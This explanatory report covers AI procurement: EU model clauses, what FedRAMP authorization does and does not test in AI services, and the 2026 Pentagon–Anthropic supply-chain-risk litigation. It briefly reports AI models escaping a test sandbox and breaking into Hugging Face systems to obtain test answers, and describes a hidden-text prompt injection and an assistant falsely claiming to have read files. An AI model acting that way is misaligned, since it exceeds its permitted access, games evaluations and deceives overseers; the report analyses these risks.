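Public bodies in the European Union can start from model contract clauses for AI that the European Commission supports. Procurement specialists published an updated set in March 2025. It has a full version for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit, and a lighter version for other systems. Buyers attach the clauses to their ordinary contracts and may change or ignore them.

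The full version of the European clauses requires a supplier to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to make human oversight possible. The supplier must also help the public body explain individual decisions to the people they affect. If a city used AI to screen housing applications, a rejected applicant could ask why, and the supplier would have to help the city answer. The GSA clause gives the agency records of what an AI system did, but it mainly protects the government's own interests as a customer. The European clauses have no counterpart to the American rules on political neutrality.

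The European clauses would give outsiders more protection, but each buyer using them has less bargaining power. A small city might have trouble persuading a large AI developer to change its standard terms, whereas GSA negotiates for agencies across the US government. However, the European clauses follow the EU's AI Act, so as that law's requirements for high-risk systems take effect, suppliers will have to meet many of the same duties whether or not the city asks for them. American agencies have no comparable federal law to rely on, so if a supplier rejects a safety term, their main option is to buy from someone else.

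## What does FedRAMP authorization check in an AI service?

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, reviews the security of cloud services for US agencies, including AI services. It checks how well the supplier protects the government's data, but not whether a model gives true answers, helps people make weapons or deceives its users.

The program grew out of the Obama administration's 2011 policy of moving agencies to the cloud. Until then, each agency reviewed every service for itself, and ProPublica notes that agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. The administration wanted a single review that all agencies could reuse. Congress wrote the program into law in 2022, according to OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*.

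### The steps of an authorization

Suppose a company wants to sell the Department of Agriculture an AI assistant that summarizes farmers' loan applications. Under FedRAMP's older route, the first step is to estimate the harm a security failure could do. The service needs a Low authorization if the harm would be limited, Moderate if serious, and High if severe or catastrophic. Loan applications contain incomes and bank details, so Moderate would probably fit.

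The FedRAMP level determines how many security controls, or safeguards, the company must have. NIST publishes the catalog of controls, and Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* counts 156 for Low, 323 for Moderate and 410 for High. One control covers repeated failed login attempts. The company describes in writing how it meets each control, then hires a FedRAMP-approved independent assessor to check the description against the real service.

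Next, an agency that wants the service, called the sponsor, reviews the evidence and signs an authorization to operate, accepting the remaining risk for its own use. Finally, FedRAMP reviews everything and, if it approves, lists the service as authorized on its public Marketplace.

A second agency can reuse the evidence but must sign its own authorization. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says "far too many people" mistakenly thought one FedRAMP authorization accepted the risk for the whole government. Under FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of new rules, an agency may not add security requirements unless its head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. An agency with doubts may therefore find it easier to reject the service than to negotiate for a safer one.

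The company has to keep showing that its safeguards work for as long as it holds the authorization. FedRAMP calls this continuous monitoring, but concedes that most people involved came to understand it as scanning for known flaws.

### What FedRAMP 20x changes

FedRAMP's older route relies mainly on documents that reviewers read at one point in time. In March 2025 GSA announced a faster route, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated evidence. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 results, in ten groups, that a supplier should be able to demonstrate. For example, the supplier must encrypt information or otherwise protect it from unwanted access, and must disable or secure a powerful account that shows suspicious activity.

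For the 20x equivalent of Moderate, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated checks of each indicator and six months of past results. A new applicant can start collecting results later if it has the means to do so. In our example, one program could confirm every hour that the database of loan applications is encrypted, and another could try to read a stored file without the key. If an engineer turned off encryption by mistake, the company would know within the hour, whereas an annual review might miss it for months.

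The usefulness of automated checks depends on how well they are designed, and suppliers do much of the design. An earlier version of the rules, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators*, required suppliers to state their own goals and pass/fail criteria for each indicator. An assessor still has to judge whether the tests are adequate. FedRAMP (2026) reports that assessors in the Moderate pilot were unsure how thoroughly to test.

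The new route also doesn't require a sponsor. A start-up used to need an agency willing to review its product before FedRAMP would consider it, which favored companies that already had government customers. GSA's *AI in Action* (2025) presents the change as a way to give agencies more AI services.

In May 2026 FedRAMP renamed authorizations "certifications" and replaced the levels with classes. Class B corresponds roughly to the old Low level, Class C to Moderate and Class D to High. Class A is a new entry-level class. A supplier can qualify for Class A without a separate check by a FedRAMP assessor if it has a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report, the audit that many corporate customers request, and provides information on seven of the indicators and several other rules. Class A suppliers have 12 months from their first federal customer to begin moving to a higher class (FedRAMP, 2026).

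### A priority route for chatbots

In August 2025 the government's Chief Information Officers Council urgently asked FedRAMP to put chatbots for federal workers ahead of other products. In this case, the customers were pressing the reviewers rather than the suppliers. FedRAMP (2025) opened a priority route on August 18 with five entry conditions:

- The service has business features such as single sign-on and different permissions for different roles.
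- It keeps customers' data separate, and anything a model learns from that data stays with the customer unless the customer agrees otherwise.
- At least five large agencies want it, or the council recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule.
- It can meet the 20x requirements within two months.

The second condition protects data, but none of the five concerns the quality or safety of a model's answers. A Biden-era draft framework had proposed a similar faster review process, open to only three services for each AI capability. FedRAMP withdrew it in January 2025, after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

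### How OpenAI got its authorization

FedRAMP added ChatGPT Enterprise to the priority list on September 2, 2025. OpenAI planned to complete its Low authorization by early November, but a government shutdown that lasted until November 12 disrupted FedRAMP's work. In December, FedRAMP (2025) expected three AI services to finish in January and said it would assess them itself, which it had never done before. The Moderate pilot had opened on November 18 to services including those on the priority list.

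On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, which other software uses to reach OpenAI's models. The authorization came just under eight months after the priority list. OpenAI says its security and engineering teams worked on implementing the indicators, collecting and validating evidence, and preparing material for assessors. It doesn't name any new safeguard or mention changing a model. Government users got a separate environment, which still lacked some commercial features, such as the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

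The authorization covers the service, and OpenAI can add new models to it. In April agencies could use GPT-5.5. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that they had GPT-5.6 by August, weeks after one of the new models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack. This was apparently the incident described in SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026), in which AI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test.

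An agency might have wanted to know whether GPT-5.6 could do something similar on a government network. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, drew a different lesson and said that companies unable to fix dangerous flaws quickly should not sell to agencies. That is sensible advice for anyone defending against fast AI attackers, but neither it nor any of the 46 indicators addresses how a model behaves inside an authorized service.

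### Where the developers stand

*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that in the fall of 2026, Perplexity became the first company to earn a Class C certificate under the complete 20x rules. OpenAI and Google hold certificates from the earlier pilots.

| Service | Status in November 2026 | Nearest older level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | 20x pilot, Class C | Moderate |
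| Google's Gemini for Government | 20x pilot, Class B | Low |
| Perplexity's Enterprise and API Platform | Full 20x, Class C | Moderate |
| Anthropic's Claude for Government | Authorized | High |
| Anthropic's 20x application | Begun, not yet certified | Not yet set |

Anthropic has the highest authorization in the table, although it looks furthest behind under 20x. It must have got it through the older route, since FedRAMP has not yet certified any 20x service at Class D. Agencies can also use Claude through Amazon's government cloud and Google's Vertex AI, both of which Anthropic lists as High.

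Anthropic explains that FedRAMP certifies cloud services, and that a model is only one component of such a service. Claude for Government has a FedRAMP High authorization and Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's ordinary business product, has none, although both receive the latest commercial models. The products differ mainly in the protections around the model, which for Claude for Government include an isolated environment. An agency therefore can't conclude from the High authorization that Claude gives safer answers in Claude for Government than in Claude Enterprise.

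### Which AI failures would an assessor examine?

The loan assistant could fail in several ways after it passed an assessment.

| Failure | Would the assessment examine it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider steals farmers' bank details | Yes | Indicators cover encryption, access, logs and the response to break-ins |
| An application contains hidden malicious instructions | Partly | Limits on access reduce the damage, but no indicator requires a test of whether the model obeys |
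| The assistant misstates a farmer's income | No | No indicator covers the accuracy of answers |
| The assistant helps an employee design a weapon | No | No indicator covers what a model may do for an authorized user |
| The assistant claims to have read files it skipped | No | Logs might reveal this later, but nobody has to test for it |

In a prompt injection attack, an applicant might use white text on a white background to instruct the assistant to send out other farmers' records. FedRAMP requires suppliers to give each user and device access only to what it needs. If the assistant can open just one application at a time and can't send email, the hidden text will do little harm. Suppliers must also look for all kinds of weaknesses, so a careful assessor might ask about prompt injection, but an assessor could complete the list of indicators without raising it.

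Some indicators sound broader than they are. One requires suppliers to use cryptography to verify the integrity of their systems. This could show that nobody has tampered with the model file, but an unaltered model can still produce false information, such as a made-up income.

A government security review could cover more of an AI service than FedRAMP authorization does. DoD's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* sets security priorities for the AI model as well as for the computers that run it. Civilian agencies have to rely on their own tests and on contract terms such as GSA's AI clause to address inaccurate answers, help with dangerous tasks, and deception.

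### Does authorization prove that a service is secure?

In 2024, FedRAMP authorized Microsoft's GCC High, a group of Office 365 services for sensitive government data, despite its reviewers' doubts. The Justice Department had approved GCC High in early 2020, and FedRAMP began its review that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved through the system and where Microsoft encrypted it. They told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely provided this detail but that Microsoft never did, even for its email service alone.

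Microsoft hired two assessors, Coalfire and later Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both privately admitted they could hardly get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to pass on such concerns in confidence, because they might not criticize a company that was paying them. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine.

FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023 after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions. Justice, which by then depended on GCC High, joined Microsoft in pressing for approval. Waterman restarted the review in 2024 with a new team, which examined only two of GCC High's many services. The team found basic problems, including in how quickly Microsoft fixed flaws, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." But refusing authorization would have affected several agencies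 that already used the product. FedRAMP authorized it on December 26, 2024, and warned of unknown risks in an attached report.

Microsoft replied that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. John Bergin, who led Microsoft's talks with FedRAMP, added that FedRAMP should accept the answers of the assessors it approves. The complaint about the missing standard is partly fair, since vague criteria had also troubled suppliers under the Orange Book. But if Amazon and Google could satisfy the same request, the missing standard can't fully explain Microsoft's trouble. Bergin's argument would be convincing only if assessors felt free to criticize their clients in official reports.

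The reviewers said they couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure. They hadn't shown that it was insecure, but its authorization can't have meant that government experts had found it secure. A better-documented failure occurred in GCC, a cheaper Microsoft service that FedRAMP had also authorized, when Chinese hackers stole officials' email from it in 2023.

GSA now says FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. ProPublica found that many agencies lack the staff to evaluate that information. Those agencies rely on the supplier and on the assessor it pays.

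FedRAMP could find a popular chatbot as hard to refuse as GCC High. The priority route favored services that several agencies already wanted, and agencies may choose a supplier before FedRAMP has finished reviewing it. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs confirmed in July 2026 that a cloud company can win a contract without holding a certificate (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). This helps new companies compete, but it could also pressure FedRAMP to approve a product that an agency has already chosen.

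### Does faster approval weaken the check?

FedRAMP authorized 49 services in fiscal 2024 and 144 in fiscal 2025, and cleared its backlog. The first 20x pilot drew 26 services, which FedRAMP (2025) says is more than its former joint board had processed in four years. Supporters can also point to GCC High, where the slow review did not protect anyone because agencies kept adopting the product in the meantime. Employees who have no approved chatbot may also paste government files into an unapproved one.

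Part of the increase came from a less demanding final review. According to FedRAMP (2025), its board let reviewers focus on whether agencies had the information they needed, instead of trying to eliminate all risk. FedRAMP also moved nearly all its staff to the backlog. By early 2026 it had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. People who had worked for the program told ProPublica that it had become little more than a rubber stamp.

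FedRAMP does not have enough staff time for many deep reviews. If each of 144 services took 480 hours, the time FedRAMP spent on GCC High before giving up, the total would be about 69,000 hours. A staff of two dozen works roughly 43,000 hours a year. Most services are much simpler than GCC High, and automated evidence saves some work, but reviewers would still have little time to question a supplier's own tests.

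FedRAMP planned to assess the first three AI services itself, which removed the conflict of interest that arises when a supplier pays its assessor. But OMB expected agencies to adopt such tools rapidly, so FedRAMP was judging products that the White House wanted in use.

A FedRAMP review is weak when reviewers can't obtain the evidence, lack the time to test it or feel unable to refuse authorization. Speed alone is probably not the main danger. A quick automated check can reveal a missing safeguard sooner than a long document can, and nearly five years of reviewing GCC High did not answer the reviewers' questions. The best way to compare the two routes would be to count how often services approved through each were later broken into, but FedRAMP does not appear to have published those figures.

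## What happens when a government customer wants fewer safety restrictions?

Buyers can also press a developer to weaken its restrictions. In February 2026 the US Defense Department told Anthropic to let the military use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The department then stopped buying from the company and declared it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security. Two courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal.

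### The contract and its limits

The military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In July 2025, Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

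Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts from the appeals court's opinion. Autonomous warfare here means Claude itself identifying a target, deciding that the conditions for an attack were met, and firing. Mass surveillance could include searching the phone, travel and purchase records of millions of people not suspected of anything.

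Anthropic also trains restrictions into the model. According to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the company has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a constitution, a written set of principles on matters such as privacy and avoiding harm.

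If only the contract bans a task, Claude may still do it for an officer who breaks the terms, and Anthropic can object afterward. But if Claude has been trained to refuse, the task stops immediately. The military's fear of a failed operation is therefore mostly about how Claude was trained and whether Anthropic might change the model or cut off access.

### The failed talks

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny reports that he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

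Anthropic and the Pentagon may have been closer on policy than their argument suggests. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operated without human involvement (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If that was accurate, Anthropic's prohibitions would rarely have blocked anything the Pentagon wanted to do.

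But someone would still have had to decide what the prohibitions covered. A ship's defenses might have to fire at an incoming missile before a sailor could approve the shot, and the Navy would want to know in advance whether its supplier considered this autonomous warfare. Meanwhile, a customer's promise to obey the law doesn't protect the supplier if the law changes or allows more than the supplier expected. According to the D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon and Anthropic had already disagreed about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation then under way.

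On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out. He had said he would never let a "radical left, woke company" dictate how the military fought. The same day, Hegseth publicly told his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and military contractors to end all business with the company.

### Two designations under two laws

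Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received it by email the next day. On March 6 the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department also canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic objected that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while telling contractors it was too dangerous to use.

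Hegseth relied on two laws, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 was the more important one in the later litigation. To exclude a supplier under this law, an agency head must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The agency head must normally notify the supplier first and let it respond, but can postpone this if the need is urgent.

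The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to spy through it, deny its use or interfere with how it works. A typical case would be a foreign manufacturer that hid a back door in a network router. The courts had to decide whether the definition also covered a supplier that, like Anthropic, openly limited its own product.

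| | 2011 supply chain law | 2018 supply chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| What the court reviewed | The designation, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors | The exclusion of Claude from the department's supply chain |
| Ruling | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld by 2 to 1 on September 25 |

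Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the 2018 law sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, as the law firm Jones Walker explains.

### Declining to buy, demanding terms and penalizing a supplier

The government did three different things to Anthropic, and each needs its own justification.

| Act | What the government did | Who felt the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding different terms | Asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses | Anthropic, as a supplier negotiating a contract |
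| Declining to buy | Canceled contracts and began replacing Claude | Anthropic, through lost Pentagon sales |
| Penalizing the supplier beyond the contract | Told contractors to end unrelated business with Anthropic | Anthropic and customers whose use of Claude had nothing to do with the military |

Any customer may ask for different terms or take its money elsewhere. JPMorgan asked its suppliers for safer software, and in 2002 the Air Force threatened to take its business elsewhere. Hegseth next tried to do something few private customers could. A company that sold boots to the Army and used Claude to write its advertisements would have had to choose between selling to the Army and using Claude, even though no military system depended on those advertisements.

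Barring contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work is harder to classify. If an aircraft maker built Claude into a system for the Air Force, the Air Force would face the limits the Pentagon had just rejected. Excluding Claude from that system follows naturally from the decision not to buy it. But the Pentagon could have written the exclusion into its contracts without calling Anthropic a danger to national security, a label that could frighten away customers with no military work.

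### Judge Lin's ruling

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked both the wider bans and the designation under the 2011 law. Her order protected Anthropic from punishment, but Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026) points out that it left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and move to other developers.

She kept to this distinction in her final ruling on August 27, writing that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice" but that the broad measures were "illegal and baseless" (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its views, and had denied the company due process by not giving it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found the action arbitrary. The only claim she rejected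 was that Trump had exceeded his authority.

The Pentagon continued to pursue work with Anthropic after the designation, which Judge Lin said was not consistent with "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur." This is strong evidence against a fear of deliberate sabotage, but weaker evidence against the lesser worry that Claude might refuse an order, since a customer with that worry could still hope to resolve it through negotiation.

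The government had the most difficulty defending the ban on unrelated business. At a hearing on July 30, Judge Lin asked what would have happened if Hegseth's original order had taken effect and barred contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyer said he could not give a categorical answer, according to Lawfare's notes, and argued that this ban was no longer part of the case.

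The ruling did not remove the other designation. In early September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for the department and the defense industry (Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military obtained AI during a war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, ruled for the Pentagon.

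Katsas relied on Anthropic's own admission that it designs restrictions into Claude. These restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. Those incidents and the disagreement about the overseas operation left the department unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Katsas concluded that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the law covered.

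He reached that conclusion by reading the law's words without regard to motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, summarizes the reasoning. The majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks controls the model's design and declines to allow certain uses, so it fits the definition even if it means no harm. In the majority's words, the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it."

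The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favored more regulation of AI. It also held that prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion afterward were enough to satisfy due process.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded from the 2018 law's wording and its history in Congress that it addressed "nefarious actors" who deceived their customers. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

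Henderson also warned that, under the majority's reading, any contractor becomes a risk once it is willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable. For example, a mapping company might license its software for disaster relief but not for choosing targets, and program the software to enforce that limit. The company would then be controlling a product to deny a use, even though the customer had read the restriction before buying.

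The law limits the secretary's power on paper by requiring him to show necessity and to consider less intrusive measures. But he makes both findings himself, and the majority said courts owe "more deference" on national security. A mapping company would have little confidence that a court would protect it.

I think Henderson's reading fits the wording of this law better, because "sabotage," "maliciously" and "extract data" all describe attacks, and "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of that list.

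 The majority's reading does address a real problem, since an honest supplier's product can fail a soldier as badly as a dishonest one's.

### Why the courts disagreed

The courts disagreed in part because they applied different laws, as AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* points out, and in part because they reviewed different measures. Judge Lin also had to consider Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors, which reached far beyond military systems. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a narrower exclusion that was easier to connect to military needs.

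But the courts also reached opposite conclusions on some of the same questions. Judge Lin thought the government was punishing Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit thought it was reacting to a refusal to sign. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishing speech. It adds that this case had direct evidence of hostility to Anthropic's views, such as Hegseth's complaint about its "sanctimonious rhetoric."

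The order of events partly supports the D.C. Circuit. Hegseth set a deadline for accepting a contract term, and he probably would not have excluded Anthropic if it had signed, even if Amodei had kept calling for regulation. But the contract dispute does not explain the ban on contractors' unrelated business, which did nothing to get the Pentagon a model with fewer restrictions. Each court was therefore most convincing about the measures that only it reviewed.

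### The petition for rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, either through the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Judge Lin's ruling.

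Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have urged the full court to take the case (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case. The prediction was based on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee Anthropic a win.

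### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a commander can't depend on a tool whose maker may object halfway through an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that a heavily restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail. At the oral argument in May, Rao described AI as "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Even a developer that meant to allow an operation might be unable to promise that its model would carry out the task.

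Another argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no control over a company's usage policy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a supplier that wants to provide an essential system and also keep control over lawful military uses of it.

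Anthropic's best argument is that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Anthropic has tested its model more than anyone else, so the customer should want to hear this. If a truck maker warned that a model's brakes could not hold ten tons on a steep hill, the Army might reasonably buy a different truck, but it would be foolish to punish the manufacturer for the warning, because the next one might keep quiet. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the department.

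This argument covers only one of Anthropic's two prohibitions. The company opposes mass domestic surveillance because it believes the practice violates fundamental rights, not because Claude would do it badly. A supplier can refuse to take part for moral reasons, but it can't claim that its technical knowledge entitles it to decide for everyone else. The people under surveillance wouldn't be parties to the contract, so they would have to rely on the courts, Congress or a supplier willing to lose the sale.

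In June a presidential memo required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depended on, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. This is a narrower remedy for the Pentagon's concern about reliability, because it addresses the danger of a sudden change without labeling any supplier a security risk. It does not remove refusals that a model has already learned, and it could delay a safety repair if the developer had to wait for approval.

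The Pentagon therefore had good reasons to demand different terms and, when Anthropic refused, to buy from someone else. It could also reasonably keep Claude out of systems that contractors built for it. But none of those reasons justified dictating what software contractors used for unrelated work, such as a boot manufacturer's advertisements.

### What rival developers accepted

The Pentagon already had other developers willing to accept its wording. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems shortly before Anthropic's deadline. Hours after Trump's order on February 27, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks.

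OpenAI also accepted use for all lawful purposes, but it said the contract limited domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. It based these limits largely on existing law and Pentagon policy. After critics called the wording too loose, OpenAI said within days that it was adding an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In April The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly included language against similar uses but gave Google no right to veto lawful decisions.

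The main difference from Anthropic's position was who had the final say. If a contract bans autonomous weapons only where Pentagon policy requires human control, the Pentagon can loosen the ban by changing its policy, whereas changing Anthropic's prohibition would have required Anthropic's agreement. GSA proposed a similar lawful-use term for civilian agencies in March and dropped it by June.

OpenAI also said it would keep control of its own safety systems. If so, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI some of the technical uncertainty it had cited against Anthropic. This suggests the dispute was at least partly about Anthropic's refusal to give up the final say, not only about whether its model might stop working.

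Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The Pentagon contract was small compared with Anthropic's total revenue, so the company had more to fear from losing other customers. In March it gave the D.C. Circuit evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. By September it said the designation had cost it billions in lost business and had hurt its reputation before it sold shares to the public.

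These estimates come from Anthropic, which had to show serious harm to get the designation suspended. According to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the judges accepted in April that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but that is far from confirming a figure in the billions.

The loss of military work is better documented. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Replacing Claude took roughly the six months the government had allowed. The Pentagon could carry out its threat to leave because other developers were ready to take over the work.

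Anthropic gained some public support. The day after Trump's order, Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps, ahead of ChatGPT. But downloads by individuals bring in much less money than large business contracts, and it is hard to tell how many companies chose Claude because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon.

Contractors have reason to be more cautious than the courts require. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). Judge Lin had struck down the ban on unrelated business, but a contractor that used Claude for both military and civilian work would have to keep the two uses separate and be able to prove it. Switching to another model might be cheaper for a small contractor.

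## When does an AI customer's threat to leave carry weight?

The Pentagon carried out its threat to leave Anthropic, but Anthropic kept its prohibitions. A supplier's response to such a threat depends on how easily the customer can switch, how much revenue it provides, how well it can judge safety before buying, and whether the customer is harmed when something goes wrong. AI customers can usually switch suppliers more easily than Microsoft's customers could in 2001, but they find it harder to tell which supplier is safer.

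| Condition | Microsoft's customers in 2001 | AI customers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of switching | Moderate for a web server, very high for Windows | Low for simple tasks, much higher for agents |
| Share of the supplier's revenue | Well under 1 percent, even for the Air Force | Usually tiny, and shrinking as developers grow |
| Ability to judge safety | Fair, since they could count patches, break-ins and staff hours | Poor, especially for rare or hidden failures |
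| Who bears the harm | Mostly the customer, with some effect on other internet users | The customer for many wrong answers, outsiders for much misuse |

### What a threat is worth to the supplier

The rule that a supplier should make a change when *C* < *pL* assumes that the change removes any chance of losing the customer. Usually it removes only part of that chance. If the chance of losing the customer is *p*₀ without the change and *p*₁ with it, the supplier gains when

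*p*₀ − *p*₁ > *C*/*L*.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million and the customer brings in $10 million of profit. *C*/*L* is then 10 percent, so the safeguard must lower the chance of losing the customer by more than 10 percentage points. Lowering it from 30 percent to 15 percent would justify the expense, but lowering it only to 25 percent would not, even though the supplier might well lose the account.

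A customer that would find it very expensive to switch is unlikely to leave, so *p*₀ is small and can't fall far. If the account is small, *L* is small. If a customer can't tell whether the safeguard exists, or doesn't suffer when it is missing, the safeguard hardly changes the chance that the customer will leave, so even a very large account gives the supplier little reason to act.

### Large customers are small accounts

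The Air Force was Microsoft's biggest publicly known critic in government. Its 2004 agreement with the company was worth about $509 million over six years, or $85 million a year. That was about 0.23 percent of Microsoft's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in June 2004, which was about $36.8 billion.

The Windows security push of 2002 cost roughly $100 million. Another copy of a program costs little to make, so perhaps 80 cents of each dollar from the Air Force was profit. In that case, the whole agreement was worth about $407 million to Microsoft, and the push would have paid for itself through this one customer only if it had lowered the chance of losing the agreement by at least 25 percentage points. A drop that large seems unlikely, because the Air Force ran its email on Microsoft's software and would have found it hard to leave.

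The push is easier to justify if other customers would follow the Air Force. Suppose nine more customers of the same size would leave if it did. The profit at risk would rise to about $4.1 billion, and the push would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of losing all ten by 2.5 percentage points. If there were only a 20 percent chance that the nine would follow, the required reduction would be about 9 points, compared with 25 for the Air Force alone. The Air Force's public warning could therefore have mattered more than its budget.

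Anthropic's Pentagon contract was an even smaller part of its business by the end. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $200 million every 26 hours, according to Fortune's report on a securities filing of November 2.

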